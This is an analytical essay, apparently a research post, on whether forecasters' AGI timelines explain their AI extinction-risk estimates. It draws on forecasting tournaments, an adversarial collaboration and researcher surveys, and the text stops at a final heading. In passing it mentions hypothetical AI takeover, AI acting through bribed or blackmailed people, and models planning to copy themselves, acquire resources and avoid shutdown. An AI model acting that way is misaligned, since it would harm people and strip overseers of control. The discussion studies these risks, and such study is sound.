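Timelines and risk could still have been related. The accuracy scores covered climate technology, nuclear weapons and other subjects as well as AI, and optimism about technology helped on some questions and hurt on others. For example, AI progress was faster than both groups expected, but hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. A participant who expected rapid progress in every field could have done well on AI, badly on climate technology and about average overall. If such participants also feared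 AI, there would be a link between short timelines and high risk without any link between accuracy and risk.

A more useful test would compare risk estimates with answers to the AI questions alone. AI progress beat most forecasts, so accuracy on those questions roughly measures how much progress someone expected. But four questions about the next few years would only roughly indicate whether that person expected AGI in 2040 or 2080.

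Within both groups, people with higher reciprocal scores, meaning they were better at predicting others' forecasts, tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. According to Hadshar, the five AI experts in the top fifth on this measure had a median extinction estimate of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. This could mean that better judges see less risk, but the scores may also partly reflect familiarity with the superforecaster community. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts with one another.

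The tournament's timelines are also old. Participants made their final forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that every group of forecasters it reviewed had shortened its estimates in recent years.

### Complaints about recruitment and effort

Several participants later said the forecasts deserved less trust than the tournament's design suggests. One wrote that the organizers had counted him as a superforecaster although he wasn't one. He said only about a third of his group took part in discussions, and that one member thought human extinction was impossible unless God decided on it. Others remembered incoherent answers, such as a higher probability of an event happening by 2030 than by 2050.

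The tournament lasted months, and about half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Some participants had lost interest by the time the two groups met, though one participant found the later discussions the best. Another doubted that written comment threads suited such complex topics.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought 59 questions were too many. He would have concentrated on a few cruxes, such as when unaligned AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability. He wrote that many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was just another round of hype. At the end, the teams still disagreed widely about whether AI would have a big impact this century, and he guessed that about half of that disagreement was over how powerful AI would become.

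McCluskey's guess gives timelines and capabilities a larger role than the closing survey does. The two may be compatible, because "how powerful" refers to more than when AI arrives. Two people can both expect AI to replace human workers by 2070 but disagree about whether it will later become far more capable than any human.

Karger doubts that lack of effort explains the disagreement, because participants in a later project spent 50 to 100 hours on AI risk and their views still hardly converged.

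A few careless, nonsensical forecasts would weaken a correlation between individual answers, though they barely affect a median. Poor recruitment can shift the medians themselves. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and people in that community often hear arguments for short timelines and for high risk from the same sources. The experts could therefore have predicted both earlier AI and more risk than the superforecasters did, even if nobody's timeline affected their view of the danger.

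The tournament's background material may also have influenced the answers. It listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%, and one critic suspected that experts had stayed close to that figure. In a survey of the public that ran alongside the tournament, the median estimate of total extinction risk was about a million times lower when the question asked for odds instead of percentages and gave examples of very unlikely events. Nobody has shown that experts or superforecasters are as easily influenced by presentation.

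### A forecasting group with shorter timelines and higher risk

Some forecasters with good records give higher estimates of AI risk than the tournament's superforecasters. Samotsvety, a small group known for strong results in forecasting competitions, gave a 25% chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe happens before sufficiently advanced AI exists. Thirteen members contributed to the estimate. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100.

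Samotsvety also had much shorter timelines. In January 2023 it gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, compared with the superforecasters' 1%, and a 63% chance by 2050, compared with 20.5%. The figures aren't exactly comparable, because Samotsvety defined AGI as a system that could pass a demanding version of the Turing test, while the superforecasters were predicting what Bostrom would say.

The group with shorter timelines again expects more risk. But the two groups nearly agree on the chance of AGI by 2100, which Samotsvety puts at 81% and the superforecasters at about 75%. If the superforecasters raised their chance to 81% without changing how dangerous they think AGI would be, their 2.13% risk estimate would rise only to about 2.3%.

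The difference between the two risk questions explains some of the remaining gap. Misaligned AI could take control without killing a tenth of humanity, and Samotsvety's figure would include that outcome. The groups also differ in ways unrelated to timelines. The tournament had many more forecasters and rewarded them for careful answers, while Samotsvety's members had probably spent longer thinking about AI and knew more about the technology.

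## Whether different timelines explain disagreement about risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical of the danger, to find out why they disagreed. Both groups thought AI would very probably surpass human thinking in almost every economically relevant field by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Whether the two groups disagree about timelines therefore depends on the milestone.

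### How the collaboration worked

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, call the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the evidence that would change their minds. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The "concerned" group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. The organizers expected this group to put the risk above 10%, and found its members mainly through the effective altruism community, including staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

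The project lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarize the other's views. The skeptics also read background material on AI risk and questioned outside specialists.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and the economy intact would not count.

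| Risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001–2% | 2.4–55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited policy responses to AI as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to pay attention. The skeptics' arguments seem to have had little effect.

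Each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group would have put them, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed. When the organizers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 1% and 32%, so the disagreement wasn't only about whether a few people would survive.

### Arrival and displacement

The groups' median answers about AI progress were close on one milestone and very far apart on others.

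| Milestone | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| By 2100 such AI exists but is not widely deployed, and has not caused extinction | 20.4% | 4% |
| The world economy grows more than 15% in a single year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI displaces humans as the primary force that determines the future | 2450 | 2045 |

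The first milestone, "powerful AI," is the closest to what most surveys mean by AGI. Differences over its arrival can't explain any of the gap in risk, because the skeptics gave it a 90% chance and the concerned group gave it 88%. If only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, the skeptics' final estimate implies a risk of about 0.13% once it arrives (0.12% divided by 0.90), and the concerned group's implies about 23%. A skeptic who adopted the concerned group's 88% would lower her risk estimate very slightly.

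To reach the last milestone, AI would have to dominate people at least as much as people dominated other species in 2023. Three of the 11 skeptics answered that this would never happen. Some participants pointed out that this dominance wouldn't necessarily be bad.

The skeptics gave several reasons why powerful AI might take centuries to displace people. They argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need humans, as had happened with self-driving cars. They also argued that an AI would need physical skills to take control of resources, and that these are harder for machines than mental skills. Two skeptics said in follow-up interviews that they expected limited gains from reading text, and would change their views if AI could learn from sensory data as people do. Some thought that societies might decide not to deploy powerful AI, or that it might cost too much.

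The concerned group thought the gap between powerful AI and displacement would be short because AI with human-level abilities would speed up AI research. One of them argued that AI wouldn't need robots, since it could act through computer systems or people it had bribed or blackmailed. The two groups' disagreement about the gap is largely a disagreement about takeoff. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the long gap that skeptics expect among the topics that need more research.

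A rough calculation shows how much the displacement date could matter. Suppose AI can cause an existential catastrophe only if it displaces humans. The concerned group's median date of 2045 implies at least a 50% chance of displacement by 2100, so its 20% risk estimate implies a 20–40% chance of catastrophe if displacement happens by then. The skeptics' chance of displacement by 2100 can't be determined from their median date alone, but if it rises evenly from zero in 2023 to 50% in 2450, it reaches about 9% by 2100. A skeptic with this timeline who accepted the concerned group's 20–40% figure would put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at roughly 2–4%.

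On these assumptions, the displacement date explains most of the 20-point gap. But 2–4% is still at least 15 times the skeptics' actual estimate, so they must also have thought AI was less likely to cause a catastrophe after displacing humans, or that displacement this century was much less likely than 9%.

The displacement date also depends partly on beliefs about human control. Someone who trusts people to keep AI under control will give a late date, or answer "never," even if she expects AI's abilities to grow quickly, and the same trust lowers her estimate of the risk. A survey that defined advanced AI by displacement would probably find a stronger correlation between timelines and risk than one that asked about cognitive ability, but part of that correlation would arise because the timeline question included a judgment about control.

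The two groups' forecasts of a year of 15% economic growth by 2070 did not overlap, with skeptics giving it at most an 11.2% chance and concerned participants at least 15%. But participants disagreed about what such growth would mean for existential risk. Ten of the 22 said it would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Among the concerned participants, six said it would lower their estimate and five said it would raise it.

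Those who lowered their estimates generally saw the growth as evidence that people had controlled very capable AI. One concerned participant reasoned that humanity would have had to survive a year with AI of that power, and would lower their estimate to about 25%. This is consistent with the argument that less time means more danger, because a forecaster can think fast progress is dangerous and still be reassured to learn that the world has survived some of it.

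### Risk over the next thousand years

At one participant's suggestion, the organizers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a much longer period: human extinction caused by AI, AI-related loss of half the human population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale because of AI.

| Probability of at least one of these outcomes | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
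| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

Each row gives separate medians, so the skeptics' figures for the periods add up to more than their total. The concerned group thought that if AI went badly wrong, it would almost certainly happen this century. The skeptics placed most of the risk later. They gave the 22nd century the highest risk, since their 20% for 2200–3023 averages only about 2.4% per century.

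Part of the disagreement about risk by 2100 is therefore about timing. A 2100 deadline excludes most of the danger the skeptics expected, even though they thought powerful AI would probably exist by then. One skeptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call James, said his view would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. He thought AGI would arrive later than others expected, then take time to become misaligned and a long time to kill everyone.

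The organizers changed both the deadline and the definition of a bad outcome, so timing doesn't explain all of the convergence. We can separate the effects of these two changes by starting with the original question.

| Question | Concerned estimate minus skeptics' | Concerned estimate as a multiple of skeptics' |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20 points | 167 |
| Any of the wider bad outcomes by 2100 | 27 points | 4.6 |
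| Any of the wider bad outcomes by 3023 | 10 points | 1.3 |

In percentage points, all of the convergence comes from the longer period, and the wider definition slightly increases the gap. In relative terms, most of the convergence comes from the wider definition. The skeptics thought serious harm from AI this century was fairly unlikely and extinction far less likely.

The two groups were also worried about different outcomes. The skeptics gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would cause the large fall in well-being by 2100, twice the concerned group's 2%. Their median probability that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.02%, compared with 12% for the concerned group. The totals of 30% and 40% therefore don't show that the skeptics expected the same catastrophe as the concerned group, only a few centuries later. They might have expected AI to make many people's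 lives much worse without ever threatening human survival.

### Measuring what would change their minds

Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, almost all about events by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance of the event and the risk of existential catastrophe if it happened. The organizers then calculated what each person's risk estimate had to be if the event didn't happen.

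They used two measures to judge the questions. Value of information is how much one person expects to learn about the risk from the answer to a question. Value of discrimination is how much the answer is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. Both are expected values, so a question about an event that would greatly change someone's views scores low if the event almost certainly won't happen.

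The best crux was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organization would find by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The forecasts of Yael, from the concerned group, and Blake, from the skeptics, illustrate how the measures work.

| | Yael | Blake |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 | 22.9% | 0.20% |
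| Chance of the METR finding | 31.5% | 15% |
| Risk if METR finds these abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 19.4% | 0.196% |

If p is Yael's risk estimate after she learns the answer and q is her estimate now, she expects her new estimate to be better than her old one by:

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

This is her expected gain in a logarithmic accuracy score. It is 0.0153 if METR finds the abilities and 0.0036 if it doesn't. Weighting these by her probabilities gives a value of information of 0.315 × 0.0153 + 0.685 × 0.0036 = 0.0073. Learning whether AI will cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.538 on the same scale, so learning METR's finding is worth about 1.4% as much.

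We calculate the value of discrimination by comparing her estimate with Blake's. Their estimates are now 22.7 points apart. The gap would grow to about 30.3 points if METR finds the abilities and shrink to 19.2 if it doesn't. The organizers used the geometric mean of the two forecasters' odds to put the chance of the finding at 22%. The expected gap is therefore 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly one point less than now. On the study's logarithmic scale for disagreement, the reduction is 5.35%.

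On this question, Blake and Yael were the median of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, so the best near-term crux would close about 5% of the typical disagreement. The gap would narrow mainly if nothing alarming happened, because the concerned participants would then become a little less worried. An alarming result would make both groups more worried and leave Blake and Yael further apart.

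### Why faster progress was a weak crux

If the skeptics' risk estimates were low mainly because they expected slow progress, impressive progress by 2030 should raise those estimates. The answers to most of the capability questions had little effect on risk estimates. The table gives separate medians for each answer.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, skeptics | Chance, concerned | Skeptics' risk if it happens / if not | Concerned group's risk if it happens / if not |
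|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 70% | 65% | 0.12% / 0.12% | 25% / 16% |
| AI alone writes review articles for good journals and top-ten phone apps | 5% | 20% | 0.20% / 0.10% | 21% / 21% |
| AI assembles a complicated model car from written instructions | 5% | 20% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 25% / 20% |
| The US economy grows by an average of 4% a year from 2023 | 10% | 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 25% / 25% |
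| METR or a similar group finds the abilities described above | 1% | 25% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% / 22.8% |

The skeptics gave AI a slightly higher chance than the concerned group did of mastering long programs by 2030, but they didn't regard this as evidence of danger. The coding question gave the concerned group's median member only 0.48% of the maximum value of information, though it seems more important for that group than for the skeptics. The questions about articles and apps and about economic growth had no value of information for the median member of either group.

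Evidence that AI could act on its own mattered more to the skeptics. The METR finding would raise their median estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Another relatively good crux was whether the computing power needed to match the best result on a major AI benchmark would fall by a factor of 100 within a month. Participants saw such a drop as a sign that AI had learned to improve itself, which would make a fast takeoff more likely. The skeptics' median estimate was 0.30% if the drop happened and 0.10% if it didn't.

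The skeptics' views may still depend on AI progress despite these small changes. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to any evidence that would raise it to 1%, so her expected updates have to be small. The organizers also asked about each event separately, and several capabilities arriving together could change the skeptics' estimates a great deal even if each one alone would change them little.

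The institute's 2026 panel gives some support to that possibility. Its median estimate of risk by 2100 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and those two scenarios differ by much more than any single capability in the table. The median expert also attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI under rapid progress, compared with roughly 30% under slow progress. The panel's experts are a different group from the 2023 skeptics, so these results don't show how the skeptics would respond, but the weak crux about coding doesn't mean that the overall pace of AI progress is unimportant.

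### Small groups of opposites

Each group had 11 people, so its median is the sixth answer, and one or two different participants could have changed it substantially. This matters most for the skeptics' median of 2450, because their answers included "never." The 405-year gap is good evidence that the groups disagreed about displacement, but its exact size means little.

The organizers chose people with opposite views on risk and left out everyone in between. This design helps identify what else divides the two sides, but it tends to exaggerate how closely other beliefs correlate with risk estimates in the wider population. As in the 2022 tournament, many of the concerned participants came through one network, and group medians can't show whether the more worried individuals expected displacement sooner.

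The conditional forecasts are less reliable than their precision implies. One question was about two AI disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on it, their median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a version with the same thresholds, it was 17%, which was below their initial estimate. They also often predicted that new AI policies would hardly change their views, yet a few then lowered their risk estimates substantially because policymakers were paying more attention to AI. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge this inconsistency and say that nobody knows whether people can make such conditional forecasts accurately. Most of the questions don't resolve until 2030.

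The participants also made their forecasts before the rapid AI progress of 2024–2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that by the spring of 2026, superforecasters and experts on its panel gave nearly the same dates for AGI. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. This fits the 2023 finding that the two sides largely agreed about the arrival of advanced AI, although the institute didn't choose its panel's experts for being worried about AI.

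The panel also forecast how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale used to compare technologies. Experts gave an average 11% chance that AI would reach the top level, alongside the rise of humans, and superforecasters gave 8.5%. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, superforecasters had raised their expectations about twice as much as experts. That suggests the two groups now also largely agree about how much AI will change society in the near term. But AI could transform society while people remain in charge, so we can't tell from these answers whether superforecasters still expect displacement to take centuries.

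## Shared worldview as the explanation

Two forecasters can disagree about both the date of AGI and its danger because they disagree about something more general, such as how fast the world changes or how far to trust a theoretical argument. On this explanation, a forecaster's outlook leads her to expect AGI sooner and, separately, to consider it more dangerous. Persuading her that AGI will come later wouldn't change her risk estimate, and raising her risk estimate wouldn't make her expect AGI sooner. Under the argument about lost time, however, the date itself changes the risk. Both explanations could be partly true.

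### Why the correlation alone can't decide

Suppose researchers could give every forecaster a score for outlook, with high scores for people who expect sudden change and trust theoretical arguments. Suppose the score has a correlation of +0.5 with risk estimates and −0.5 with arrival years. If nothing else connects the two answers, the correlation between them is the product of the two links:

r = (−0.5) × (+0.5) = −0.25

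The correlation among the safety leaders in the 2026 survey is also −0.25, but a direct effect could produce the same figure. If outlook played no part, and forecasters raised their risk estimates by a quarter of a standard deviation for each standard deviation earlier they expected AGI, the correlation would still be −0.25.

Path analysis, a standard method for this kind of problem, combines the two explanations in one formula:

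r = d + a × b

Here a is the effect of outlook on the arrival year, b is the effect of outlook on the risk estimate, and d is the direct effect of the arrival year on the risk estimate, all in standard deviations. Many combinations of a, b and d give the same r.

| What connects the two answers | a | b | d | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook only | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Arrival date only | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
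| Some of each | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.125 | −0.25 |
| Outlook, partly offset by a belief that waiting is dangerous | −0.5 | +0.7 | +0.10 | −0.25 |

In the last row, every forecaster thinks AGI would be more dangerous if it came later, yet those with short timelines still give higher risk estimates.

An outlook has to influence both answers strongly to produce a strong correlation between them. It would have to account for about 60% of the variation in each answer to produce an r of −0.6, compared with only a quarter for an r of −0.25.

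### The general factor of doom

Heninger got the idea for his hypothesis from a survey of climate experts. Experts who expected severe damage from climate change and had little confidence in current efforts to limit it were more opposed to geoengineering, which includes deliberately cooling the planet. He had expected the opposite, since people who think the main plan is failing have more reason to consider a backup.

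He guessed that each expert first forms a general sense of how bad climate change will be, which he called a "general factor of doom", and then answers specific questions to match. He thought people should instead answer the specific questions separately, combine the answers into several plausible futures, and only then estimate the overall risk.

To test for a general factor, Heninger proposed asking questions that all bear on doom but have no obvious connection. For example, climate experts could estimate how much 1°C of warming would weaken the Asian monsoon, and how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040. The first question is about physics and the second is mostly about politics, so if the same experts gave gloomy answers to both, and to other questions like them, a general sense of doom would be a likely reason.

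For AI, he listed nine questions:

1. How long will it be until someone develops AGI?
2. How abrupt will takeoff be?
3. Are good values fragile, or are two similar ethical systems about equally good?
4. How hard is it to teach an AI a value system?
5. How hard is it to make an AGI corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown?
6. Will simple alignment failures happen before catastrophic ones?
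7. How likely is human extinction if nobody solves the alignment problem?
8. How hard is it to design good governance for AI research?
9. How hard is it to put that governance in place and enforce it?

If each of the nine questions has one gloomy and one hopeful answer, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers, and only one is entirely gloomy. Heninger suggested choosing a set at random and trying to write a plausible story of the future that fits it. If most sets turn out to be plausible, we would need to explain why so many people hold views close to one of the two extremes.

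Heninger accepted that some of the answers should be correlated. For example, someone might sort the questions into those about whether AGI is simple and those about whether aligning things is hard, and expect correlations within each category but not between them. Someone who expects AGI to resemble people might think that aligning AGI is about as hard as governing people. Heninger claimed that because these arguments predict different correlations, it would be surprising if the answers to all nine questions were correlated.

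One commenter on his essay answered all nine questions, mostly gloomily, and put the chance of extinction above 90% if nobody solves alignment. But the commenter didn't expect teaching values to an AGI to be hard, and thought good governance would be relatively easy to design, though hard to enforce. The commenter said the gloomy answers came from a single model of how AI will develop, and that people who reason well should end up agreeing on most of the questions anyway. The two more optimistic answers are easier to explain by such a model than by general pessimism, but one person's answers can't show how most people form their views.

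Other commenters doubted the climate example. An expert who thinks cutting emissions is essential may see geoengineering as a rival policy that would take pressure off governments to cut them. An expert can also oppose a policy while believing it would work. The survey that prompted the hypothesis may therefore not be an example of it.

Heninger said he had no good evidence for a general factor in AI, only a vague impression, and he found no sign of one in a quick look at the 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers. He compared the idea to the halo effect, in which one good or bad belief about a person or brand affects every other judgment about it, but he thought the general factor was less emotional. People have detailed and plausible arguments for futures that go entirely well or entirely badly, and he suspected they neglect the mixed ones.

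### Agreement across different risks

The best evidence that a forecaster's general outlook affects their risk estimates comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that predictions were "highly correlated across topics". Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons use. The announcement doesn't give a figure for the correlation.

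In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger suggested that these answers might reflect how fragile or resilient people think the world is. Some people may expect regulation to fail and countries to struggle to cooperate, whatever the issue. He wanted to ask forecasters how close the world came to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. If people who fear AI think the world came closer than other forecasters do, some of their fear probably comes from beliefs unrelated to AI.

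Estimates for different risks might also be correlated because AI could cause some of the other catastrophes, for example by helping someone design a pathogen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, forecasters who attributed more of the total catastrophic risk to AI argued that it is becoming involved in every path to catastrophe. Others saw the main non-AI dangers as largely separate from AI. Someone in the first group could raise her estimates for pandemics and nuclear war because she expects powerful AI, without contradicting herself.

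People also use probabilities differently. One forecaster may write 5% for something that feels unlikely, while another with the same feeling writes 0.1%. The first would look more worried about every risk. If forecasters also estimate the chance of AGI by 2040, this habit could affect that answer too, and so create a correlation between timelines and risk even among people whose underlying views are the same. It wouldn't affect their answers if they estimated the year of AGI instead.

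The tournament also provides some evidence against uniform pessimism. Experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same probability, about 0.004%, that causes outside human control, such as an asteroid impact, will drive humanity extinct by 2100. Karger had thought that experts might be more worried about everything, and he took this agreement as evidence that they aren't. But anyone can use the long record of asteroid impacts to estimate that risk. A general outlook would have much more influence on questions without such a record, and those are the ones the two groups disagreed on. On nuclear war, for example, specialists put the risk of extinction at about 0.5% and superforecasters at 0.07%, a gap almost as large in relative terms as the one on AI.

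An outlook can produce a correlation between timelines and risk only if it affects expectations about both. A belief that the world is fragile would affect risk estimates (link b in the formula above), but there is no obvious reason why it would affect timelines (link a) in the way needed. Someone who expects wars and pandemics might even expect them to delay AGI.

### Slow change, long arguments and trusted peers

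Expecting the world to change slowly may be a better explanation because it affects forecasts of both when advanced AI will arrive and how risky it will be. Rosenberg and colleagues found this expectation among the skeptics in their 2023 adversarial collaboration. One skeptic pointed out that old technologies often stay in use longer than predicted because people underestimate how attached others are to them. Another wrote that AGI is much harder to build than experts think and will take longer. The same outlook made rapid human extinction seem unlikely to the skeptics.

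The concerned group instead compared advanced AI to the arrival of a more intelligent species. Less intelligent species have often gone extinct after such arrivals, as many large mammals did after humans reached most continents. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The skeptics thought it extraordinary to claim that AI would kill everyone when humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it extraordinary to claim that people would go on living safely alongside something smarter than they are.

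They also disagreed about long arguments. Three skeptics named this as their main disagreement with the other side. They argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong, and that long chains of specific events rarely happen. A concerned participant called Teshi described this as "default-success" reasoning and contrasted it with "default-failure", in which survival requires many things to go right. With five steps that each have a probability of 50%, the probability of extinction is about 3% if extinction requires all five, and about 97% if survival does. Two people could therefore use the same probabilities and reach nearly opposite conclusions because they chose different defaults.

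One question measured how much each group trusts theory. Participants estimated how their risk forecasts would change if, by 2030, someone found a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had considered it carefully thought should work. Both groups gave this a 5% chance. It would lower the concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe from 25% to 2%, but wouldn't change the skeptics' estimate. The answers may partly reflect how much each group trusts the panel that would decide whether the solution counted, because the concerned group would choose its members.

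Two other questions directly tested the influence of peers. The skeptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried about AI. It had 1.15% of the maximum value of information for skeptics, but only 0.43% for the concerned group. The concerned group found it more informative to know whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own risk estimates by 2030, which had 2.43% of the maximum value for them and none for the median skeptic.

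Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were more likely to have treated a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of important new evidence than to have simply deferred to their friends. Either way, peers could help produce a correlation between timelines and risk. If people in one community hear that AGI is close and dangerous, and people in another hear that it is distant and manageable, timelines and risk estimates will spread together, even if nobody thinks one follows from the other.

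Personality may matter too, but this is mostly speculation, because neither the study nor the tournament gave participants a personality test. The skeptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails, so the organizers thought they might be more conscientious. Early readers of the study guessed that the concerned group would be more open to new experiences. A commenter on the tournament's results made the same guess about its experts, and added that people worried about AI might score higher on neuroticism, a tendency toward anxiety.

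This evidence about outlook all comes from 22 people, whom the organizers chose because they disagreed about risk. Rosenberg and colleagues describe patterns in what participants wrote but didn't score anyone's outlook, so we can't estimate a or b from the study. The link to timelines also depends on the milestone, since the two groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans but not about whether powerful AI would exist by 2100. The organizers didn't ask for a median year, so the skeptics might still have expected powerful AI several decades later than the other group did, but still before 2100.

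### Field's survey of AI researchers

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field tried to measure researchers' general views of AI. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI on a five-point scale.

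Field found two clusters of beliefs, one in which AI is a controllable tool and another in which it is an uncontrollable agent. People who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own tended to agree that we can always turn them off and that fears of catastrophe are generally overstated. People who expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

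These clusters are weaker evidence for a general outlook than they may seem, because several of the statements are closely related in meaning. Anyone who thinks that AI will have no goals and that we can always turn it off already has good reason to think the danger is overstated. Heninger's test requires questions that are less obviously connected. The closest match in this survey is a statement that some AIs may deserve moral concern for their own welfare, and agreement with it correlated little with the other beliefs.

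Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that AIs with very different goals would pursue similar sub-goals, such as staying switched on. People who were more familiar with it tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so the two answers shared about 5% of their variation. Another was scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Among those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

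Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. That could be true, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from an AI safety fellowship, and adding a few people who are both well informed and worried would create some correlation between knowledge and worry even if knowledge didn't affect anyone's views.

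Field's survey asked when respondents *want* AGI, not when they expect it. The options were never; "eventually, but not soon"; soon, but not as fast as possible; and as fast as possible. People who wanted AGI sooner tended to hold the tool view and to be less worried. If we mistook these preferences for forecasts, we would conclude that people who expect AGI sooner see less risk, the opposite of the pattern among the safety leaders. But when people want AGI depends partly on how risky they think it is. Someone who thinks AGI would be a harmless tool has little reason to delay it, whether she expects it in 2030 or 2080.

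Another statement, "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", is closer to a forecast. About 42% of respondents agreed with it, and Field reports that agreement was highly correlated with other beliefs. However, it combines a view about timing with a view about worry. Someone who expects AGI in 2070 but thinks preparation should start now would disagree with it, as would someone who expects harmless AGI in 2030. Because the statement is partly about worry, responses to it would correlate with responses to other statements about risk even if people's expected dates did not.

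The statement that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI does not have this problem, because it is not about danger. Someone who agrees with it will probably expect AGI sooner. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
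| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Safety researchers were the most optimistic about existing methods and the most worried about catastrophe. Academics also had slightly more faith in existing methods than people in industry and were slightly more inclined to worry. We can't infer much about individuals from three group averages, and all nine averages for the safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only about seven of them answered.

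### When a common cause is reasonable

A shared outlook can be a belief about how AI works rather than a bias. A forecaster might believe, for example, that intelligence is simple to build and hard to direct. She thinks a general learning method with enough computing power will produce AGI, so she expects it soon. She also thinks that developers who build it this way won't understand what goals it has learned, so she considers it dangerous. Both estimates follow from the same belief, and her timeline needn't itself affect her view of the risk.

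A forecaster could think that intelligence is simple to build but not that it is hard to direct, and so give a low risk estimate. Simple methods that produce AGI soon would probably train it on a great deal of human writing, which Forethought thinks could make it easier to align. If most people who expect AGI soon also think it will be hard to direct, we can ask what argument connects the two beliefs for them and whether it is a good one.

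A specific belief about AI also implies little about other subjects. It gives the first forecaster no reason to think that a natural pandemic is likely or that governments can't enforce rules. If she is pessimistic about those too, she either has separate reasons or is relying on something like Heninger's general factor.

Even a well-argued outlook reduces the value of counting heads. If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of ρ with one another, their average estimate is about as informative as that of this many independent forecasters:

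n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the errors of 100 forecasters have an average pairwise correlation (ρ) of 0.2, their average forecast is about as accurate as that of five independent forecasters. This is true whether they share a temperament or a respectable theory, because in either case they would all be wrong together.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

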